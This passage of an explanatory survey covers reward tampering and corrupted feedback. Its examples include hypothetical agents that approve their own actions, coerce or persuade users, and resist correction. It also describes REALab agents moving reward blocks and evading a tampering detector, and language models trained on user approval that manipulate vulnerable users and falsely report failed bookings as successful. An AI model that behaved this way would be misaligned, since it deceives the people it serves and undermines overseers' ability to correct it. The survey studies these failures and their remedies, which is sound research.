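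| Adviser | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 |
| Fool | 4 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward visits the fool and brings in everything.

### The records, the view and the person

An agent can corrupt the stored feedback, the user's view of events, or the user herself. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the first with AIgov, a hypothetical agent that runs a city's water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents train it by entering their preferences on a website. While trying out improvements to the site, AIgov learns that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them. Its submissions gradually outweigh those of the residents, who can still enter preferences but no longer have much effect on the reward model.

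The user can also be mistaken about what happened even when the records are accurate. In a real case that Everitt and Hutter cited in 2018, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the human judge honestly reported what she saw.

An agent may also corrupt the user herself, through drugs, false memories or threats. One hypothetical robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever she gives less than the maximum reward. She gives rewards with a remote control that requires her fingerprint and sends its signal through an encrypted channel, but neither precaution helps, because the robot coerces her and never touches the channel.

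Persuasion is a milder method. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds tells its user that people who choose rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, then asks which she prefers. She answers "rocks", and the reward model records that preference. Because the record correctly reports her answer, Everitt and Hutter classed the data in 2018 as misleading, not corrupted. They pointed out that a more intelligent reward model would not be misled, because it would infer that the question allowed only one plausible answer, which therefore revealed nothing about her wishes.

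### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter distinguished two reasons why an agent might choose a policy that corrupts feedback. The agent has a *direct* incentive if it prefers the policy because the corrupt feedback will make the reward model give higher rewards. It has an *indirect* incentive if it prefers the policy for any other reason and the corruption is a by-product.

The formal definition compares two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that produce every sequence of actions and observations with the same probability and differ only in the feedback they generate. The agent has a direct incentive to corrupt feedback if it assigns the two policies different values. In most real situations no such pair exists, since an agent has to act differently to corrupt feedback. The definition therefore uses a hypothetical agent that can set the corruption separately from its ordinary actions.

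One example uses a reward model that works like a database. It stores a reward for each history of actions and observations, and returns the latest entry when the agent looks up that history. If the true reward is always below ½ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, an agent that leaves the database alone can expect a total reward of at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. An agent that adds an entry at every step giving its current history a reward of 1 can expect $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least twice as much.

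Punishing an agent's first attempts to corrupt the feedback may not deter it. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, while giving false feedback earns nothing for 20 steps and then, once the reward model has learned from it, 1 per step. Without discounting, the two totals are equal at step 40, and false feedback has the higher total after that. An agent that plans fewer than 40 steps ahead would not start giving false feedback, but it would also be worse at any task that needs long plans. The designer could make the reward model learn more slowly, which would prolong the unrewarded phase, but the model would then be equally slow to learn from honest corrections.

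As an example of an indirect incentive, suppose AIgov closes the public libraries to save money, and would have done so whatever the effect on the feedback. Residents who relied on library computers can no longer reach the website, so the data now leaves out the people most likely to object. The reward model therefore learns that closures are popular, and AIgov closes more services.

Everitt and Hutter consider an indirect incentive dangerous mainly when it reinforces itself in this way. Otherwise the agent will eventually adopt a policy that does not corrupt the feedback, and the user can then correct the reward model. In their formal example, one action adds an entry to the database that assigns the maximum reward to repeating the action at the next step. An agent that takes this action once, even by accident, may keep repeating it forever. Decoupled feedback, which concerns situations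 other than the agent's current one, can train the reward model against the action beforehand. But they add that one can always define an even more corrupting action that also overwrites this feedback.

### Which feedback should score an imagined future?

A planning agent at time $k$ has to score a state $S_t$ that it imagines for a later time $t$. By then, the reward model will have received more feedback. Everitt and Hutter (2018) defined three rules for what to do about that feedback, which in the notation used here are:

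$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stationary:}\quad & R\big(S_t;\, RM(D_{1:k})\big)\\[4pt]
\text{dynamic:}\quad & R\big(S_t;\, RM(D_{1:t})\big)\\[4pt]
\text{counterfactual:}\quad & \sum_{\tilde d} P\big(\tilde d \mid h, \pi^{\text{safe}}\big)\, R\big(S_t;\, RM(\tilde d)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The stationary rule uses only the feedback received so far. The dynamic rule adds the feedback the agent predicts it will receive by time $t$. The counterfactual rule uses the feedback $\tilde d$ that a fixed safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, would have produced. The agent estimates this feedback from everything it knows, $h$.

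The **stationary reward** rule applies current-reward-function optimization to a reward model. Everitt and Hutter prove that a TI-ignoring agent that follows it has no direct incentive to corrupt future feedback. A TI-considering agent will resist correction here too, if necessary by incapacitating the people who supply the feedback. In a version of the grid where the expert and the fool chase the agent to deliver their opinions, it runs from both. If the expert catches it, it then flees only from the fool.

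A TI-ignoring agent still changes its plans midway and has no reason to seek feedback. It also fails to use what it knows about people's preferences if the reward model hasn't learned it yet. For example, if the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing but the reward model hasn't, the agent will steal until someone objects. An agent with dynamic reward would expect the objection and might never start.

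**Dynamic reward.** The agent takes into account that its reward model will learn, so its current plans don't conflict with its later ones. But it can also plan to influence what the model learns, which gives it a direct incentive to corrupt the feedback if the reward model is naive. The database example is one such case. According to Everitt and Hutter, this rule is also the closest to what model-free agents optimize.

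They suggest a corruption test as one repair. Let $\hat P(\theta \mid D)$ be the reward model's belief, after feedback $D$, that $\theta$ is the intended reward function. The agent may use a policy $\pi$ only if it expects no change in any such belief on average:

$$\hat P(\theta \mid D_{1:k}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat P(\theta \mid D_{1:m})\big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

AIgov's self-approval fails this test, because AIgov can predict that the reward model will end up indicating that residents approve of everything. Honest policies can fail too. If the agent already knows that the user prefers diamonds but the reward model doesn't yet reflect this, asking her will shift the model in a direction the agent can predict. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that in some cases no policy will pass.

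The test can also pass a bad policy. Suppose the reward model assigns equal probability to the user wanting diamonds and wanting rocks, and the robot replaces her answer with a coin toss. The average belief stays at one half, so the test allows it. If the coin is closer than the user, the robot will prefer the coin. Stuart Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) relates Everitt and Hutter's model to one of his own. Both include the idea of an *uninfluenceable* learning process, in which facts outside the agent's control determine which reward function is correct. Commenting on the post, Ryan Carey suggested that such a process requires the agent to have no effect in any individual case. The coin toss fails this stricter condition, although it has no effect on average.

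With **counterfactual reward**, the real feedback affects the score only as evidence about what the user would have said if the safe policy had been acting. In the grid with the expert and the fool, the safe policy might stay in the left half, where it can reach only the expert. An agent that has met both advisers can work out what the expert would have reported and pursue that, even if it has just talked to the fool. The agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the feedback, and unlike an agent with stationary reward, it keeps the same objective over time.

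To use the rule, the agent has to simulate a second course of events and train a reward model on the result, which takes a lot of computation. The safe policy must also happen to visit situations that prompt informative feedback, because the agent can't ask its own questions instead. If the user objects to something the safe policy would never have done, the agent may disregard her correction unless it changes the estimate of what she would have said in the simulated course of events. Yet corrections to the agent's actual behavior are a main reason for training the reward model while the agent acts.

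### Learning the intended reward directly

A more radical design drops the separate reward model. The agent tries to maximize the intended reward, $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, without ever observing it, and treats feedback purely as evidence about $\Theta_*$. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid S_{1:t}, D_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(D_i \mid \theta, S_i).$$

The last factor is the *likelihood*, the probability of receiving this feedback in this state if the user's wishes were $\theta$. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the user wants rocks. The expert says "yes" if she does and "no" if she doesn't, so a "yes" raises the probability to 100 percent. The fool says "yes" in both cases, so his answer leaves it at 50 percent. The answer to the robot's question about the afterlife is only slightly more informative than the fool's.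 If 99 percent of people who want rocks would answer "rocks", and so would 95 percent of people who don't, that answer raises the probability only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 percent.

A Bayesian agent cannot expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction, so it passes the corruption test whatever it does. It also has no use for the coin toss, because it knows the coin is unrelated to the user's wishes. Everitt and Hutter conclude that if the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions and carries information only about the user's wishes, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative. This goal is mostly desirable, but they note that forcibly interrogating the user would also serve it.

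All of this depends on the likelihood, which describes how feedback relates to the user's wishes. The agent cannot learn it from experience because it never observes those wishes. The designer must therefore specify the likelihood in advance, including what feedback looks like after the agent has tampered with it. A common choice is to assume that people act roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. That assumption fails for a user who has been drugged or threatened, even if it holds for one left to herself.

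If the designer writes a likelihood that gives a fool's answers as much weight as an expert's, the agent may consult both and average their answers. Worse, an agent with a faulty likelihood can become confident in the wrong reward function and then dismiss the user's corrections as uninformative. Everitt and Hutter propose making the agent indifferent to changes in the likelihood, so that it won't resist when the designer repairs the likelihood. Counterfactual reward avoids some of the difficulty because it requires predicting what the user would say, which an agent can learn to do from what people actually say, as long as people respond the same way in the actual and counterfactual situations.

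### Language models and simulated users

Developers who train language models on users' reactions mostly reinforce whatever earned approval, without any of these protections. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, the form in which companies receive such feedback.

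The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

- In therapy-like talks, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of answers that encouraged it.
- In booking tasks, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see.
- In advice on actions, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and was in a better mood afterwards if they did.
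- In political conversations, the user liked agreement.

Harmful behavior appeared in all four within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the risks of smoking and endorsed extreme political opinions. Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became markedly more harmful. The false booking reports corrupted what the user saw, as the robot hand did, while the advice on smoking worked by changing what the user did and felt. The model had no access to the stored labels, so it could not use AIgov's method.

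In the therapy-like talks, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users approve of harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and gave the others sound advice. The descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint. The model trained in this setting scored no worse on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) than it had before training.

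The researchers tried two remedies, and both did less than they had hoped. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking tasks the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

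The researchers told the simulated users what to approve of, so training unsurprisingly produced a model that supplied it. They concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The more informative findings are that the model could single out 2 percent of users, and that filtering redirected the manipulation in one setting instead of ending it. The results do not show a model planning to corrupt its training, and reinforcing approved answers was apparently enough to produce the manipulation. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on longer ones, of up to ten, was too unstable to increase the harm. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

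*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the last figure could reflect a low starting rate. The models behaved this way despite instructions to stay truthful.

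### Feedback from real users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its later report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the model because the users who tried it liked it. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear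 how much the ratings contributed.

A live experiment at Meta isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of this prediction relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

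| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28 percent gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Many people leave a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight therefore began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

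This was reward gaming, not feedback tampering. The reward model stayed fixed while the chatbot trained, so the chatbot exploited a misleading pattern in old data but could not change that data. The difference would disappear if Meta retrained the reward model on the new conversations, because the chatbot's early goodbyes would then have shaped the feedback. Such retraining is common, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, though it studies users who exploit this loop, not models that do.

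Developers have since become more cautious about these signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, reports that models that predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs up when exchanging thanks and good wishes at the end of a conversation, but not when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so the predictors favored wordiness and flattery. The predictors could also score an answer by recognizing the type of task, such as romantic role-play, without assessing its quality. The developers kept them only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviors over several time spans, so that developers can see which behavior a hack is inflating and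 penalize it. This should expose a chatbot that collects hearts by ending conversations early, but it would be less useful against one that misleads people without changing what they do next.

People do not always notice when an adviser works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that they chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. The researchers had given the adviser its objective, so the experiment does not show how often training on ratings would produce such an adviser, but training on ratings like these would have rewarded it.

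## Feedback about situations the agent is not in

In most of these cases, people rated a conversation that the model had just steered. *Decoupled feedback* is feedback about situations the agent is not in, or actions it has not just taken. A model that misleads a user in one conversation has less influence over her opinion of a different one, or of an action it has only proposed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows when such feedback allows an agent to learn the intended reward.

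### The robot in the shower

Their example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. To model this, they use a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*, an ordinary decision process with a corruption function $C_s$ for each state $s$. The function turns the intended reward $R^*(s)$ into the observed reward $\hat R(s)$:

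$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(R^*(s)\big).$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. $C_s$ turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. The model applies whatever the cause of the corruption, so it covers both the boat that circled in a lagoon and an agent that hijacks its reward signal.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's failure by its *regret*, the total intended reward that the best policy for its environment would collect minus the total that the agent collects. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$. Its worst-case regret, $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi)$, is the largest regret its policy $\pi$ has in any environment in the class.

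Their *No Free Lunch* theorem concerns a class that includes every possible intended reward function and every possible corruption function. In such a class, every policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi').$$

Even the best policy can therefore do no more than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. These observations fit at least two worlds:

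| | Intended reward for showering | Intended reward for baking |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 0.8 |
| World B | 1 | 0.2 |

In world A the shower is corrupt, and in world B the kitchen is. Since the robot observes the same rewards in both, it behaves the same way in both. Always baking gives a regret per step of 0 in world A and 0.8 in world B, and always showering gives the reverse. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 0.4 in each world, and no policy has a regret below 0.4 in both. The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image of this kind, in which each intended reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observations the same.

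Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because without any limit on corruption the observed reward has no connection to the intended one. Designers may know that some states are safe, such as the lab where they built the robot. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most $q$ of the other $n$ states, which they call risky, are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the robot can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have an intended reward of ½ or more.

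Even then, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can do almost as badly as possible, because it goes to the shower and stays. The less obvious result is that an agent that tries to maximize the *intended* reward can do just as badly. This agent treats observed reward only as evidence and has no wish to inflate it. Yet if two or more states may be corrupt, there are classes of environments in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step of

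$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

in the long run. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

The second agent fails because, after visiting every state, it settles on the one it expects to have the highest intended reward. The same observations fit an environment in which that state has the lowest intended reward, $1/n$, and the state with the lowest observed reward has an intended reward of 1. Only those two states need to be corrupt. The agent cannot detect the mistake from its observations, so it stays in that state.

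This is a worst case. A robot that starts out suspicious of perfect scores would avoid the shower, but it would then fail in a house where the perfect score is accurate and the next-best one is corrupt.

### Checking one state from another

In standard reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails, so it has no other observation that could show the reading is false.

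The decoupled version of the model lets the robot observe rewards for states it is not in. When the robot is in state $s$, it receives an observed reward $\hat R_s(s')$ for a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if $s$ offers no information about $s'$. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, a person might tell it that standing in the shower is worthless. A corrupt state can distort any reward the robot observes from that state, but not the rewards it observes from other states.

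Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn the whole intended reward function if each state $s'$ meets at least one of two conditions:

- The robot can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state.
- The robot can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt ones.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most $q$ of the observations are wrong, so at least $q+1$ are right, and the right ones all agree. For example, suppose that up to two places in the house are corrupt, and the robot can observe the shower's reward from five:

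| Robot's location | Observed reward for the shower |
|---|---|
| Shower | 1 |
| Bathroom doorway | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 |
| Hall | 0 |
| Bedroom | 0 |

If the shower's intended reward were 1, the kitchen, hall and bedroom would all be corrupt, which is one more than the limit, so the intended reward must be 0. Without the bedroom, the observations would split two against two, and either answer would require two corrupt places, which the limit allows.

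The robot could still break such a tie with other information. Suppose it knows from the safe lab that its charging dock has a reward of 1, but observes 0 for the dock from the bathroom doorway. The doorway must then be corrupt, which leaves at most one corrupt place among the shower, kitchen and hall. Two of these three give 0 for the shower, so 0 is correct. Everitt and colleagues note that ruling out corrupt states in this way would allow a slightly weaker condition than theirs.

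An agent that maximizes expected intended reward, which failed before, now succeeds, and its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The theorem guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. The proof uses a robot that wanders at random, and its upper bound on the expected number of steps is

$$4D\,|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}\,|\mathcal{S}|^3,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $D$ the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. For ten states, four actions and $D = 5$, this comes to about 21 billion. A robot that explored sensibly would need far fewer steps, but it would still have to visit enough places to compare them.

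Ordinary reward meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, because the reward in each state gives information only about that state. Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the robot receives them in the lab. Stories can meet the second, because an agent can read or hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere.

Learning by watching a person who knows the intended reward is a borderline case, because her actions mostly give information about states within easy reach of the current one. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. The person's choices affect what happens next in only one of them, and the agent misperceives her actions in that state. The agent concludes that she likes the state she was trying to leave, and stays in it permanently.

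All of this assumes that errors depend on where the agent is. If the person herself believes that running the shower all day is good for the pipes, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room, and the majority vote will confirm it. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can alter that function, for example by bribing the people it consults.

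### Choosing at random among good options

For agents without a second source of information, Everitt and colleagues propose *quantilization*, an idea they take from the researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random among good options instead of always taking the best. Their simplest version explores until it has visited every state, picks at random one of those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. If at most $q$ of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states are corrupt and high rewards are common, setting $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$ limits the regret per step to

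$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06.

They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average intended reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs:

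| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time and observed a reward of about 0.92. A quantilizer that chose with equal probability among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the grids with one, two and four goal tiles. The results were close to this with two or four goal tiles but lower with one, especially at $\delta = 0.8$, the value the formula recommends. The formula's guarantee of at least 0.64 does not apply here because most tiles have a low reward. Results also varied widely between runs because a quantilizer that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays on it.

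Quantilization therefore works best when honest options are numerous and nearly as rewarding as the corrupt one. In the boat race, for instance, circling did not score much more than racing, so Everitt and colleagues expect a quantilizer could choose among many winning policies by giving up about 20 percent of its score. An agent that can hijack its reward signal would probably have to give up much more.

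### A simulated world with movable rewards

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built REALab, a simulator for studying agents that can corrupt their feedback. An ordinary simulator sends the agent its reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, the reward goes through a *register*, a pair of blocks in the simulated 3D world. The distance between the blocks along one axis represents a number. A program writes the reward by positioning one block, and one step later the agent receives whatever number the blocks then represent.

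The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the block that the program repositions corrupts a single reading, while moving the other block also shifts every later reading. The first case resembles overwriting a reward signal once, and the second resembles changing the reward function. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the function is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step if the agent receives the same numbers.

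They also extend the corrupt-reward model. At each step the agent takes an action and can submit a query $k$, such as a question about some other action. The designer's program returns feedback $F$, but a corruption function $c$ may alter it on the way, so that the agent receives

$$\hat F = c(s', k, F).$$

The corruption depends on the new state $s'$, and so on the action the agent has just taken.

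In the main task, the agent collects apples. Small ones are worth 1 each. A large one is worth 10, and the agent can reach it by standing on a sensor that unlocks a door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved. The first, trained on ordinary reward, went straight to the registers, carried the blocks away and ignored the apples. The second copied a demonstrator's actions and left the blocks alone. The third received a score for the long-term value of each action and maximized that score one step at a time. It collected apples until its path took it near a register, then picked up a block and carried it around.

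Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". An agent that tampers there is unlikely to be safe in the real world, but one that passes may still tamper elsewhere, because real feedback offers many more ways to interfere. The registers also have little to do with collecting apples. Agents did not explore enough to discover tampering when the registers were too far from the apples, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. The experiments therefore show little about how often agents would discover tampering unaided, though researchers can use them to compare designs in the same world. Each register holds only one number, so REALab in this form could not test current-reward-function optimization, which requires access to a whole reward function.

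### Judging one action while taking another

The same group used REALab to test a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The remedy starts with *approval*, a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Since the score already covers the future, the agent can be *myopic*, meaning it maximizes only the next score. A myopic agent gains nothing by crossing the room to reach a register, but it still gains by moving a block already within reach.

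One solution would be for the agent to describe each action to a person and wait for her score before acting. The action could not corrupt its own score, but she would have to respond at every step before the agent could continue. *Decoupled approval* avoids the wait as follows:

1. The agent draws an action $a$ from its policy, and separately draws a query action $k$ from the same policy.
2. It takes action $a$, which may corrupt the feedback.
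3. The approver scores $k$, and the agent receives that score plus any corruption.
4. The learning algorithm makes $k$ more or less likely according to the score, and makes no use of $a$.

One example in the paper has two actions, here called "work" and "push". Work has an approval of 1. Push has an approval of 0, but taking it adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives.

| Action taken | Score if the query is "work" | Score if the query is "push" |
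|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Push | 11 | 10 |

A standard agent gets a score only for the action it takes. It gets 1 for "work" and 10 for "push", so it learns to push. With decoupled approval, the score is for a queried action instead, and the query is as likely to be "work" after a push as at any other time. If the agent pushes half the time, the average score is 6 for "work" and 5 for "push". This difference of 1 equals the difference in approval, and it stays the same if the agent pushes more often, because both averages rise equally.

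The general proof uses the *policy gradient*, a method that adjusts the policy's parameters $w$ in proportion to the score. Let $d(s,k)$ be the approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the corruption in the state $s'$ that follows action $a$. The average adjustment is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(s,k)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big].$$

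The first term is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. The corruption is a separate factor in the second term because it depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so any increase for one is offset by decreases for others. The second term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is.

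The approver does not need to recognize tampering for this to work. But the agent has no reason to avoid tampering, and may still knock a block over on its way to an apple.

### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues trained most agents for about 100 million steps. They counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10. The table shows the results for the apple task, with two learning methods for the approval agents:

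| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Intended reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

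The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its tampering rate of 6 percent is a reasonable estimate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with the policy gradient had the same rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from myopic approval alone, which reduced tampering from 78 percent to 26 or 18 percent. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by at least half.

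The detector was a neural network trained to recognize tampering. It penalized the agent in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability exceeded one half. When tested on an agent that had trained without it, the detector ended 98 percent of episodes. But the agent that trained with it eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46 percent of episodes.

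Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. All the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes. The researchers had trained the approver for this task to penalize tampering, and that alone may have kept the rate low.

They also generated 1,000 small random environments with ten states, four actions and corruption larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80 percent of the approver's own intended reward. The policy-gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 with decoupling and in 35 percent without it. These environments satisfy the proof's assumptions by design, so the result mainly confirms that the method works in practice when the assumptions hold.

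The approver in all these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and could score every action at every step. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work with human approvers, who make mistakes and cannot supply millions of scores. The main results also average only two training runs per agent, although the runs differed little.

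### Where decoupled approval fails

The proof requires corruption to add the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, a chatbot might tell its user that flattery is good for her, which would raise her approval of flattery but not of anything else.

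Suppose push now adds 10 only when the query is also "push". If the agent pushes with probability $p$, the average score for "push" is $10p$, while the score for "work" is always 1. Decoupling still favors work when $p$ is below 0.1, but above that the agent learns to push more and more. A self-aggrandizing action is therefore less dangerous if the agent rarely tries it at first. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might be provable for such cases.

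Corruption can also erase information. If taking the push action replaced every score with 10 for one step, the agent would learn nothing from that step, but it could still learn from the steps on which it worked instead of pushing. If the replacement were permanent, no later score would be informative, and decoupling could not fix this.

Uesato and colleagues found that even when the assumption holds, a simple decoupled version of Q-learning can still learn to tamper. The agent draws the action and the query independently, but from the same policy, and the policy changes during training. When the policy favors push, the agent both pushes more and asks about push more. High corrupted scores then coincide with queries about push, even though those queries do not cause them. Dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query corrects this, because frequent queries then get no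 extra weight. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected algorithm favored work more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected one did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning without decoupling did so in none.

Decoupling also makes the approver's job harder, because she has to judge an action that the agent did not take and imagine what would have followed. This may be easy for "turn left" but difficult for "reorganize the accounts". Yet decoupling is most useful for large actions like reorganizing the accounts, because a single one can include a long series of steps that tampers with the feedback. The proofs cover only agents that learn about each state separately. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether tampering incentives could return when an agent generalizes from one situation to another.

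### Later work

Another way to deal with corrupt feedback is to identify it and leave it out of training. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) takes this approach within the corrupt-reward model. Uesato and colleagues object that such methods either need resource-intensive checks or preserve the incentive to tamper if the detector has any loophole, as theirs did. They recommend combining detection with decoupling, so that the agent gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses.

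Later researchers kept approval more often than separate sampling. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues for judging each action instead of rewarding the final outcome. An assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction might shift their preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Penalizing this would require measuring it, which is difficult when each step looks harmless.

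*MONA* combines myopic training with approval from an overseer who judges how useful each action will be, without seeing its results. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better code according to separate, high-quality tests. This advantage depends on keeping results out of the approval, since hacks that took several steps could return when the researchers let results influence it.

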